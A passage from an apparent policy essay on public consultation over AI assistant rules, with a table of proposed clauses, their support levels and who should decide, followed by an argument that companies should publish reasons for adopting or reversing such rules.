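The strength of each claim therefore varies by clause. The last column of this table is a judgement, not a finding:

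| Clause | Support (%) | Who suffers most if the rule is wrong | Best placed to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank medical sources | 64 | The user | Experts, with public approval |
| Always say that the assistant isn't a doctor | 81 | The user | The user, after a first notice |
| Give crisis hotlines to suicidal users | 76 | The user, who may be unable to judge | Experts |
| Keep accounts of atrocities abstract | 76 | Readers and survivors | The public for the default, then the user |
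| Refuse persuasive arguments for violence | 88 | The people under attack | The public, including people on each side |

The company appears nowhere in that column, although it would carry out every rule, could suspend one in an emergency, and would have to decide cases that nobody foresaw. The simplest way to limit this wide discretion is to hold the company accountable for how it uses it. Before a consultation, a company could promise to adopt any proposal above a certain level of support in every group or publish its reasons for refusing, and to publish its reasons for any later reversal. OpenAI did part of this in August 2025 when it explained why it wasn't adopting some popular proposals. If it had also promised to explain reversals, Hurwitz could have compared its reasons for dropping erotica in March 2026 with those it gave for postponing it seven months earlier.
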